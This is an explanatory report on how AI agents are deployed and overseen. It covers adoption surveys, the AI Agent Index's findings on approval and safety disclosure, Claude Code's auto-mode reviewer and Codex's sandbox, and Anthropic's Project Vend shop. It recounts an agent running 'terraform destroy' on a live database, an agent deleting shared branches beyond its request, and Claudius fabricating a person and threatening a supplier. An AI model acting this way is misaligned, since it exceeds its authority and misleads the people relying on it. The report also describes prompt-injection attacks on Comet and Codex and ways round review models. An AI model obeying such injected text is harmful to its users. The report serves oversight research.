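These builders were cautious mainly because agents were unreliable. When 29 respondents ranked their difficulties, 38 per cent put technical performance first and 3 per cent put governance first. The interviewed teams gave quality priority over security, and assumed that limits such as read-only access would also provide security. If unreliability is the main reason for limiting agents, builders may relax the limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues think human oversight could last as a deliberate design principle. Their data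 can't show which will happen, since the interviewed teams were using models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

### How many companies use agents

McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveys them each year. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report answers that 1,719 people gave in May and June 2026. The survey's definition of an agent is close to real-world agency: a system that acts "in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps by itself. Respondents said how far their organisations had got with agents:

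| Use of agents | Large firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2026 | Smaller firms, 2025 | Smaller firms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling in at least one business function | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Piloting or experimenting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| No use of agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

Large firms here are those with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Most of the change came from firms expanding their use of agents they were already trying, since the share of large firms with no agents fell by only three percentage points. Smaller firms hardly changed. Different people answered each year, so small differences may only reflect who responded, but the rise from 27 to 40 per cent is too large to explain that way.

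A firm counts as scaling agents if it has expanded their use in a single function, and most have not gone much further. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the functions with the highest rates of scaling across all respondents were IT at 12 per cent, knowledge management at 11 and software engineering at 10. Even at companies that say they are scaling agents, most departments may not be using them at that level.

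The percentages are shares of respondents, not companies. The 2025 edition also surveyed individuals, with 1,993 participants at all levels of their organisations, according to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*. Two of them could have worked for the same firm. More than a third of the 2026 respondents worked for large companies, which make up a tiny fraction of the world's businesses, so an average over the whole sample would greatly exaggerate how many companies use agents.

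Respondents also decided for themselves what fitted the definition. Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest that some would have included systems that can only read. Tinkoff and colleagues report how widely firms use agents, but their results don't distinguish firms that require approval for every action from firms that require none.

A company can use agents widely while most of its AI use still consists of chatbots. Among McKinsey's respondents, 47 per cent reported scaling chatbots across the enterprise, while roughly 20 per cent reported scaling agents. Stein cites an analysis of OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models. By late 2025, tool calling by agents accounted for about 15 per cent of the text that passed through it. That figure includes tools that only read, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, who use agents more than the public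 does. AI systems therefore probably changed something outside the conversation in well under 15 per cent of all AI use at that time.

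## The AI Agent Index: what 30 products allow and disclose

McKinsey's survey doesn't show how much approval the firms require. The products offer some evidence, because their developers decide which approval steps, stop buttons and barriers to include. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, records these features in 30 well-known products, along with what each developer had published about safety testing.

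### How the researchers chose and checked the products

The researchers used AI models with web search to help them find 95 candidates. A page on their methods, the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, gives the conditions for inclusion:

- The agent had to work with little human oversight, plan towards a complex goal, make at least three tool calls by itself, have write access and handle a range of related tasks.
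- The product had to attract at least 10,000 searches a month or 20,000 GitHub stars, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or be prominent in some other way, such as by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body.
- Members of the public had to be able to use the product as it came, and for more than one specialised purpose.

Auto-GPT was a candidate but did not make the final list, and neither did the programming agents Cursor and Devin. OpenClaw, which became famous a month after the cut-off date of 31 December 2025, was not a candidate.

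Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total. Each researcher covered the same fields for all 30 products, to keep the standard consistent. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and these reviews found discrepancies in only 37 fields. The team relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and opened accounts where it could, but ran no experiments. In December 2025 it sent the developers their draft entries and gave them about four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23 per cent had replied by publication, and the team received substantive comments on just four products. The Index is therefore a better guide to what companies tell the public than to how their products behave.

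### Autonomy, approval and stopping

Staufer and colleagues used the five levels of autonomy from Feng and colleagues, in which the user approves at level 4 and only observes at level 5. They sorted the products into three types:

| Type | Products | Examples | Usual autonomy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | ChatGPT, Claude Code, Manus | Levels 1–3, with exceptions | Command-line agents ask before editing files or running commands |
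| Browser | 5 | Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon | Levels 4–5 | Mostly before risky steps, such as logging in or paying |
| Enterprise | 13 | Microsoft's Copilot agents, HubSpot's Breeze, Zapier | Levels 1–2 while a customer builds the agent, 3–5 once it runs | Depends largely on the customer's settings |

Chat products vary widely in how much they do without the user's approval. In an ordinary conversation, ChatGPT always waits for further instructions after it replies, according to its AI Agent Index entry, so each new message works as a form of approval. But it can also spend a long time on a "deep research" task, working at level 3 or higher. Claude Code, which the researchers also class as a chat product, reaches level 4 with auto-approve on.

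Customers of enterprise platforms usually build an agent in a visual editor, where they choose what it may do, which limits apply and what triggers it, such as an incoming email or a change in a database. On six of the platforms, including those of Microsoft, Google and IBM, customers can choose to let a triggered agent complete its task without any human involvement.

The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products, but none for Breeze, IBM's watsonx, n8n or Alibaba's Mobile-Agent. On some enterprise platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If a company's refund agent started paying the wrong people, the company might also have to switch off the agents that answer its email.

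Staufer and colleagues also report that users of five products can't easily intervene during a run, and that two of these, Comet and Browser Use, offer no means of user involvement at all. That is too strong for Comet, whose AI Agent Index entry states that a user can pause or stop the agent at any time. But the user can't correct it. Someone who sees Comet choosing the wrong travel date can halt the booking, but can't supply the right date and let the agent carry on. The paper also counts Browser Use as a browser agent, while the AI Agent Index website lists it as an enterprise product.

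### What developers disclosed about safety

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, sandboxing, the risks a developer assessed, its internal test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, schemes for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Across 30 products, that makes 240 fields, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them (133 in the first version of their paper). The main counts were:

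- 9 products had a documented sandbox or similar isolation.
- 9 had no documented guardrails of any kind.
- 25 had no published internal safety results.
- 23 had no information about testing by outsiders.
- 18 had a scheme through which outsiders could report security flaws.

In *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), the University of Cambridge's press release about the Index, lead author Leon Staufer said developers were "much more forthcoming" about what their agents can do. Developers do describe product features at length, but the gap between capability and safety disclosure is smaller for test results. Nine products had published capability scores, five had published internal safety results, and most had published neither.

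The index's best-known finding is that only four of the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy came with safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The paper says all four have an agent-specific system card, but elsewhere it says only two products do, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The smaller number may be closer to a strict count. For Claude Code's safety results, the Index refers readers to the card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that can run inside it. That card has a section on the misuse of agents, but it isn't a separate report on Claude Code. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a model and doesn't appear under that name among the 30 products. The total is between one and four, depending on how strictly one reads "agent-specific", and all of those cards come from three companies.

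The press release states that browser agents had the highest share of missing safety information, at 64 per cent, followed by enterprise agents at 63 per cent, but these two labels were probably swapped. The first version of the paper gives the counts as 67 of 104 fields for browser agents and 25 of 40 for enterprise agents. At eight fields per product, that would mean 13 browser agents and five enterprise agents, but the index covers five browser agents and 13 enterprise agents. Either way, the two types were almost equal, and both disclosed less than chat products, which lacked information in 43 per cent of fields.

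### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the agent combined two earlier products: deep research, which compiles reports from many sources, and Operator, which controls a web browser. The agent could also run code and connect to outside services such as Google Drive. Unlike WebGPT and ChatGPT's browsing plugin, it could book appointments and fill a shopping cart.

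At the launch, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the product experimental and advised people not to use it yet for high-stakes tasks or with a lot of personal information. He also recommended giving it only the access a task required, because attackers might trick it into revealing private data. *AI agents*, a heise online news report on the Index, points out that such advice is difficult to follow because an agent needs access to things like email and calendars to be useful.

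OpenAI did not rely on the warning alone. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry describes these safeguards:

- The agent worked on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, not on the user's own machine, and its tool for running code had limited network access.
- It needed the user's input for some actions, such as buying the items in a cart.
- Sensitive tasks required the user to watch, and the user could take control or stop the agent at any time.
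- OpenAI trained the model to resist prompt injection and refuse harmful tasks.
- The agent's memory was off at launch, which would have kept a malicious website from extracting details of the user's earlier conversations.

The virtual computer protected the files on a user's laptop, but not the user's accounts. Orders placed from inside it were real, so for purchases the approval step at checkout mattered more than the virtual computer. Aldo Cortesi, an early user, wrote in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* that the agent saved him $80. It compared prices, filled a cart and then handed over to him to enter his card details. The Index places the product between levels 2 and 4, because the user can share the work but the agent sometimes goes ahead if the user doesn't answer its question.

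OpenAI tested the agent for prompt injection, cyber misuse and the ability to work autonomously, among other risks. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran external tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stricter safeguards for that risk as a precaution. OpenAI disclosed far more about this product than most developers did about theirs, but it ran the prompt injection tests on internal data, so outsiders can't repeat them.

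### Perplexity Comet

Perplexity, an AI search company, released the Comet browser eight days before ChatGPT Agent. It advertises Comet for jobs such as sorting email, ordering groceries and keeping track of finances. The agent works inside the user's own browser, which may already be logged in to their email, bank and several shops, so it can reach much more than an agent on a separate computer with no passwords.

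The evidence that Comet acts without asking for approval is weaker than the Index suggests. Staufer and colleagues write that Comet has no approval gates like ChatGPT Agent's and proceeds autonomously once started. The product's AI Agent Index entry is more tentative, placing it at level 4 or 5 because the researchers had not seen it ask for approval. An article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, describes an update that made the agent get explicit permission before logging in to an account or completing a purchase. The article was online by 20 November 2025, more than a month before the Index's cut-off. The account is second-hand, but if it is correct, the Index's best-known example of an agent without approval steps required approval for at least those two actions.

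The researchers found no sandbox, internal safety results, outside tests or benchmark scores for Perplexity's Comet browser. Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection and said Comet used such defences, but outsiders still found serious flaws in 2025. Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that Comet could treat text hidden in a web page as commands. Another attack used a specially made link to extract data from services the user had connected.

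Comet's requests to websites also look like those of a person using Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant", so websites should not treat it like programs that copy pages in bulk. Amazon disagreed and took legal action in November 2025, partly because Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it used Amazon's shop. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that attached a cryptographic signature to each request, which lets a website recognise the agent and block it. As with the gym booking, a user can give an agent access to an account even if the business has not agreed to deal with agents.

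### HubSpot Breeze

HubSpot sells software for keeping track of customers. Companies create a Breeze agent by filling in a template, and the agent can work with customer records and other company tools. Each action needs approval unless the person building the agent changes that setting. A company can also have an agent start automatically whenever a record changes, and it can then run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues therefore place Breeze at levels 1 to 3 while someone is building an agent and at level 5 when the agent runs automatically.

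The AI Agent Index describes HubSpot's focus on internal records as "a natural sandbox" that limits outside effects. Security company Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* similarly concludes that potential damage is limited because Breeze can't run arbitrary code or reach files on the computer that hosts it. But Breeze works on a company's real customer records, not copies. An agent that starts whenever a record changes could repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed, and the Index found no documented way to stop it.

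HubSpot's safety information consists mainly of certificates for data protection and security. The company also hired PacketLabs to try to break into the product but did not publish the methods or the results. In March 2026, after the Index's cut-off, HubSpot released new approval controls for the tools that work with customer records, according to Rework's *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents* (2026).

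### Does missing documentation mean missing safety work?

HubSpot's unpublished test shows that a company can do safety work without reporting the results. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss internal evaluations. They make the same allowance for the five Chinese products, only one of which had a published safety framework. They mark a field "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they confirmed that something didn't exist. An empty "known incidents" field, by contrast, may simply mean that nothing has gone wrong.

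The low response rate is weak additional evidence against the developers. A company with good test results had a reason to point them out, but the correction period ran over the holidays, from 12 December to 11 January. A company that wanted to keep its results private could not have improved its entry by responding, because the Index accepts only public information.

Many enterprise developers would also dispute how the Index measures safety. They treat safety mainly as data security, for which most have certificates from auditors, and they leave many of the limits on an agent to the customer. Leaving limits to the customer is partly reasonable, because HubSpot, for example, can't know in advance which records a customer will connect or how much harm a mistake would do. But customers can't choose sensible limits without knowing how often the agent fails, and they can't learn that from a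 data security certificate.

Staufer says in the University of Cambridge press release that an agent's safety depends on its planning, tools, memory and rules as well as its underlying model. Developers that build on another company's model might point to that company's safety tests, but those tests may not cover the rest of the agent. Comet's flaws, for example, arose from the way the product handled web pages and links, and a test of the model in an ordinary conversation could easily have missed them.

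Staufer also describes the developers' selective reporting as a weaker form of "safety washing", in which a company publishes reassuring principles but little evidence. That description fits a company that withholds its test results but not one that never ran the tests, and readers can't tell from the Index which companies did which. The counts are strong evidence that customers and regulators can't check most of these products for themselves, but only weak evidence about how many developers test them. A customer has little reason to assume that unreported tests went well, since a developer with good results would usually gain by publishing them.

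### The 2024 edition and later corrections

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025) by Stephen Casper and colleagues, covers 67 systems as of the end of 2024, about half of them released in the second half of that year. It similarly found that developers gave plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about how they managed the risks.

For 2025 the researchers chose fewer products so that they could study each in more depth, which means the fall from 67 to 30 isn't evidence that there were fewer agents. The 2024 edition also included research systems and robots, according to its *Further Details* page, and its criteria did not require a product to be popular or its developer to be large. The researchers kept only nine of the 2024 fields unchanged. Comparing the totals therefore can't show whether developers became more open. The finding that 24 of the 30 products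 came out or received major new agent features in 2024 or 2025 is also partly a result of selection, because a list of prominent products at the end of 2025 leaves out older agents that had already failed.

The researchers have revised some figures since they first published the 2025 edition. The February press release listed 198 of 1,350 fields as having no public information, while the AI Agent Index website now lists 227. The paper passed peer review and appeared at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026. The 2025 edition is still the latest, although some of the products have changed considerably. OpenAI has apparently retired ChatGPT Agent, according to the product directory AI Agent Store.

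## Claude Code and Codex: from permission prompts to automatic approval

Staufer and colleagues counted two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, among the few highly autonomous products that came with safety results. In 2025 a person normally decided whether such an agent could take a risky step. By late August 2026, another AI model made that decision by default on four of the subscription plans that include Claude Code.

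### Prompts, sandboxes and unrestricted use

It is hard to limit a coding agent by choosing its tools, because programmers may want it to run almost any command. Anthropic relied instead on Claude Code's permission prompts, which stayed on by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users could avoid the prompts, which were to run the agent in a sandbox or to approve everything automatically with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

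Each choice had a drawback. Users who approved every action could not leave a long job running unattended. A sandbox was safe, but users had to configure it for each new capability, and any job that needed the internet broke the isolation. For example, a sandboxed agent could rewrite and test an airline's booking page but could not publish it. Skipping the prompts took no effort but gave no protection.

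OpenAI combined a sandbox with permission prompts in Codex. When Codex runs on a user's own computer, it can edit files and run commands inside the project's folder without asking, but it needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The computer's operating system enforces these limits, so they still hold if the model loses an instruction, as Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent apparently did.

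This design produces far fewer prompts than asking about every action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, about one in 14, would have interrupted the user.

### Codex and the internet

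Codex first appeared on 16 May 2025 as a cloud service. Each task ran in a separate container on OpenAI's computers, with a copy of the user's code. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) explained that the agent had no internet access while it worked, so it could use only that code and software the user had installed beforehand.

OpenAI began letting users turn on internet access 18 days later, on 3 June. Sam Altman announced that access was "off by default" and involved "complex tradeoffs", as Willison reported in *Codex agent internet access*. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists risks including prompt injection, theft of code or passwords, and malware. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, but the report contains a command that sends information about the user's latest change to a stranger's server.

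Users who turn on internet access can limit the agent to particular websites and to requests that are meant only to read data. OpenAI had put the second restriction on ChatGPT's browsing plugin in 2023. Willison thought the approach sensible but pointed out that OpenAI's preset list of common programming sites had 71 entries, any of which might let an attacker extract data.

OpenAI kept Codex's network access off by default while giving it other kinds of access. In April 2026 it announced that Codex could operate a user's computer and the applications on it. By then more than 3 million developers used Codex each week, according to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026).

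### Altman's two hours

A default protects only people who leave it on, and Altman soon turned his off. At a question-and-answer session with developers in January 2026, he said he had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer but gave in after about two hours because "the agent seems to really do reasonable things," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*. When he retold the story at another event, he said he had promised himself never to let Codex control the computer without checking what it was doing, but gave in "because it was so useful," according to the machine-made transcript in Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI*.

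Altman assumed that other people were doing the same, and it worried him. Agents are very convenient and their failures, though possibly catastrophic, are rare, so he expected people to stop checking and hope for the best. He feared that society would "sleepwalk" into trusting complex models before anyone had built the security systems to contain them. Security gaps or a model's misaligned goals might then go unnoticed for weeks or months.

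A short trial is unlikely to reveal rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a user who watches it complete 100 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of not seeing it happen. Altman therefore learned from two hours of reasonable behaviour that Codex was useful, but he learned almost nothing about the failures he feared.

Codex has a setting that removes both the sandbox and the approvals. Its documentation nicknames the setting `--yolo`, short for "you only live once", and marks it "not recommended". OpenAI's rules for its own staff are stricter than Altman's practice was. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that the company does not run Codex with open-ended access to outside networks.

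### A deleted database

A month later, on 26 February 2026, one of the failures Altman had in mind happened to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer using Claude Code. He lost the live database of a course platform run by DataTalks.Club. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Grigorev described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published on alexeyondata.

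Grigorev had let Claude Code run commands on his account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform. The agent could also run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform keeps a "state file", which lists the systems it manages. The loss happened in four steps:

1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without copying the state file. Terraform therefore treated his existing systems as missing and began creating new ones.
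2. He noticed the long list of additions, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied his old Terraform files to the new computer. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. He didn't notice.
4. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates individually. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue.

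The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and all the automatic backups Grigorev could see. AWS staff found one more copy and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. A single table contained 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev had given Claude Code permission to delete live systems, so it did not bypass any restriction, though he never meant it to use that permission on the course platform. He had also rejected Claude's advice to keep his new website separate from the platform, because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He blamed himself and said he hoped people would learn from his mistakes (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*).

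A permission prompt might not have saved the database, because Grigorev saw what the agent was about to do and thought it was reasonable. He needed to know which systems the command would delete. He now has the agent produce only a plan of the proposed changes, which he reads before running the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection in AWS, which stops anyone from deleting the database without first removing the protection, even when the agent and its user make the same mistake.

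### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve nearly everything the agent asks to do. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 per cent in its first account of auto mode and 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show that this is happening. If 97 per cent of the agent's requests are harmless, a careful user will approve about 97 per cent of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. That is only slightly better evidence, because a plan for a new feature gives a programmer much more to disagree with than a request to run a routine test.

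In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Anthropic found that 5 per cent allowed every command outright, and that another 43 per cent had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule allows almost as much as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had rules of the same kind.

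A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off, which is consistent with the growth of auto-approve among experienced users. The prompts were on by default as a precaution, but many users did not supervise Claude Code that closely.

### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project's folder, without review. The reviewer checks whether most other actions fit the user's request, and blocks any that appear destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the project. Claude can then try a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user for approval again. A separate check scans the material the agent reads for prompt injection.

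The reviewer is mainly meant to stop agents that go beyond what the user asked for. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused versions of code. The agent tried to delete the shared versions on a server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. Nothing had tricked the agent, but the user had not clearly authorised the deletion.

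Auto mode became the default in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Preview for the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users as an option |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that it will become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week |

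In August, Enterprise and API customers still had to turn on auto mode themselves. Anthropic said it planned to make it their default within about a month. In October, it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default in their organisations.

Anthropic also broadened its recommendation. The March announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), offered the feature as a safer alternative to skipping permissions but still advised people to use it in isolated environments. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the reviewer missed 17 per cent. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a big improvement for people who skipped all the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who checked every action carefully. By August it was recommending auto mode for most users, based on a comparison of the reviewer with what people typically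 do when they see a prompt.

The new default automatically changed sessions only for users who had never chosen a setting and were still receiving prompts. Users who had already chosen another setting kept it, though some saw a one-time suggestion to switch. So users who had made skipping permissions their default still had to opt in, although they had the most to gain from a reviewer.

OpenAI released a comparable option called Auto-review in April 2026, in which a separate agent judges requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI kept the user as the default approver.

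### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment on how well people use permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The research company recorded each decision, and Anthropic tested auto mode on the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped 143 (13.6 per cent), and auto mode stopped 937 (89 per cent).

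Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. People who review commands the way these testers did would add almost nothing to the automatic check.

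Fatigue explains only a small part of the testers' failure. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits Anthropic's account of approval fatigue, but the testers were already missing about 83 per cent early on. Many may not have read the prompts, or may not have understood the commands, and asking less often would not solve either problem.

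The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer working on a live system, because they had no data of their own to lose and may have assumed that the study's software was safe. The 13.6 per cent figure therefore probably understates how well people protect their own work, though nobody knows by how much. But Grigorev had years of data at stake and also let a destructive command run. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still catch fewer than half as many as auto mode.

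A reviewer that blocked everything would get a perfect score on this test, so interpreting the result also requires knowing how often auto mode blocks harmless actions. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent, so auto mode evidently doesn't achieve its score by refusing most requests.

At the rates in the experiment, auto mode would let through as many dangerous commands as a person only if it received nearly eight times as many. It may well receive more than a person would, because people use it to give agents longer jobs. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At the self-driving company Nuro, one agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. An agent doesn't make nine times as many mistakes just because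 it stops less often, but a mistake can continue for hours when nobody is present. Grigorev contacted AWS within about an hour because he was at his computer when the platform went down.

### Evidence from real sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how much harm each session had caused and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

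The difference supports Anthropic's case, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would fall without any improvement in safety. Auto mode was also optional then, and the people who chose it may have been doing different work.

Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test it against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 attacks that Anthropic had not seen and tried each one 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or fraudulent payments.

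Auto mode contributed little to this result, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all the attacks without it. With the permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced the full set. Zero successes also doesn't show that every attack would fail. Even if the 72 attacks were a random sample of all possible ones, the result would be consistent with about 4 per cent of attacks being able to succeed, and real attackers don't choose at random.

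The evaluation gave better evidence for automatic review in OpenAI's Codex. The same attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19 per cent of the time when Codex had full access, and 5.8 per cent of the time under Auto-review. That difference combines the effects of the reviewer and the sandbox. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

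Another outside company, Apollo Research, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The attacks were deliberately harder than ordinary mistakes, so neither figure is an estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use.

### Willison's objections

Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Doing better than the testers doesn't make that rate acceptable for a hospital's records or a company's only database. Anthropic partly agrees, since it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

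Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Unlike an agent making a mistake, an attacker can deliberately search for whatever a reviewer fails to recognise. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that, later that month, an outside researcher reported getting past auto mode in small tests. The samples were too small to give a general failure rate, but they show that attacks can succeed even though none did in the commissioned evaluation.

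Willison (2026) also objects to relying on another model. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, written when the preview came out, he argued that AI-based protection is unpredictable by nature, since a model may approve an action in one session and block it in another. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. An agent with no network connection can't send a password to a stranger, even if a model approves the action. OpenAI's researchers concede that they do not expect Auto-review to provide firm guarantees either.

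Anthropic answers that people remove strict limits because they are so inconvenient, and its usage figures support this. A sandbox also can't tell good uses from bad ones when a job requires the access. Grigorev wanted his agent to delete some systems from his AWS account, and any sandbox that allowed this would probably have let it delete the others too. Fixed limits are best when the agent doesn't need the dangerous access, but when it does, a person or a program has to judge each action.

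Codex combines a sandbox with a reviewer when Auto-review is on. Some customers Anthropic chose to feature also add stricter rules to automatic review. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live systems with Terraform and AWS. Grigorev was using the same tools.

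## Project Vend and Muse: agents given money and personal accounts

People who let an agent shop, sell things or answer their email often know less about what it is about to do than programmers using coding agents, who can read a command before it runs, though many don't. A mistake can also cost them money immediately. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that companies were holding back agents that buy things by themselves. About a month later, by the end of March, Anthropic had Claude running a small shop in its office, though people still made the purchases. In September 2026, Meta released Muse, an agent for the general public that can pay at an online checkout.

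### Project Vend's first shop

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad where customers checked out. Anthropic ran it for about a month with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the two companies wanted to see how the simulated results carried over to a real business. The shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius.

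Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic published these instructions with a placeholder for the starting balance. The agent could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change checkout prices. Its email tool, meant for contacting wholesalers and hiring people to restock the shelves, could not send real emails. Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler without telling the model, and they also restocked the shelves. Claudius therefore could not pay an outside company by itself, but it could lose money by setting bad prices, making bad promises or asking people to buy the wrong things.

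It did all of these, and the shop lost money. The steepest drop in the shop's funds came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and offered them for less than they had cost. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

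Customers could also talk Claudius into discounts. It offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all its customers. On a drink bought for $2 and sold for $2.50, that discount would turn a 50-cent profit into a loss of about 12 cents. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced that it would stop, but it resumed within days. Its safety training held up better than its commercial judgement, and it refused when customers teased it by ordering sensitive items or asking for instructions on making harmful substances.

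The strangest failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. The threat had no consequences, but an agent with a working email account could have contacted other suppliers.

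Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office shop. It blamed a lack of suitable tools and the model's training as a helpful assistant, which seemed to make Claudius too willing to give customers what they asked for.

### The second phase

For the next phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent got a system for tracking customers and orders, an inventory that always displayed what each item had cost, and a web browser for checking prices and delivery times. It could also create payment links, so customers could pay before it ordered anything. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

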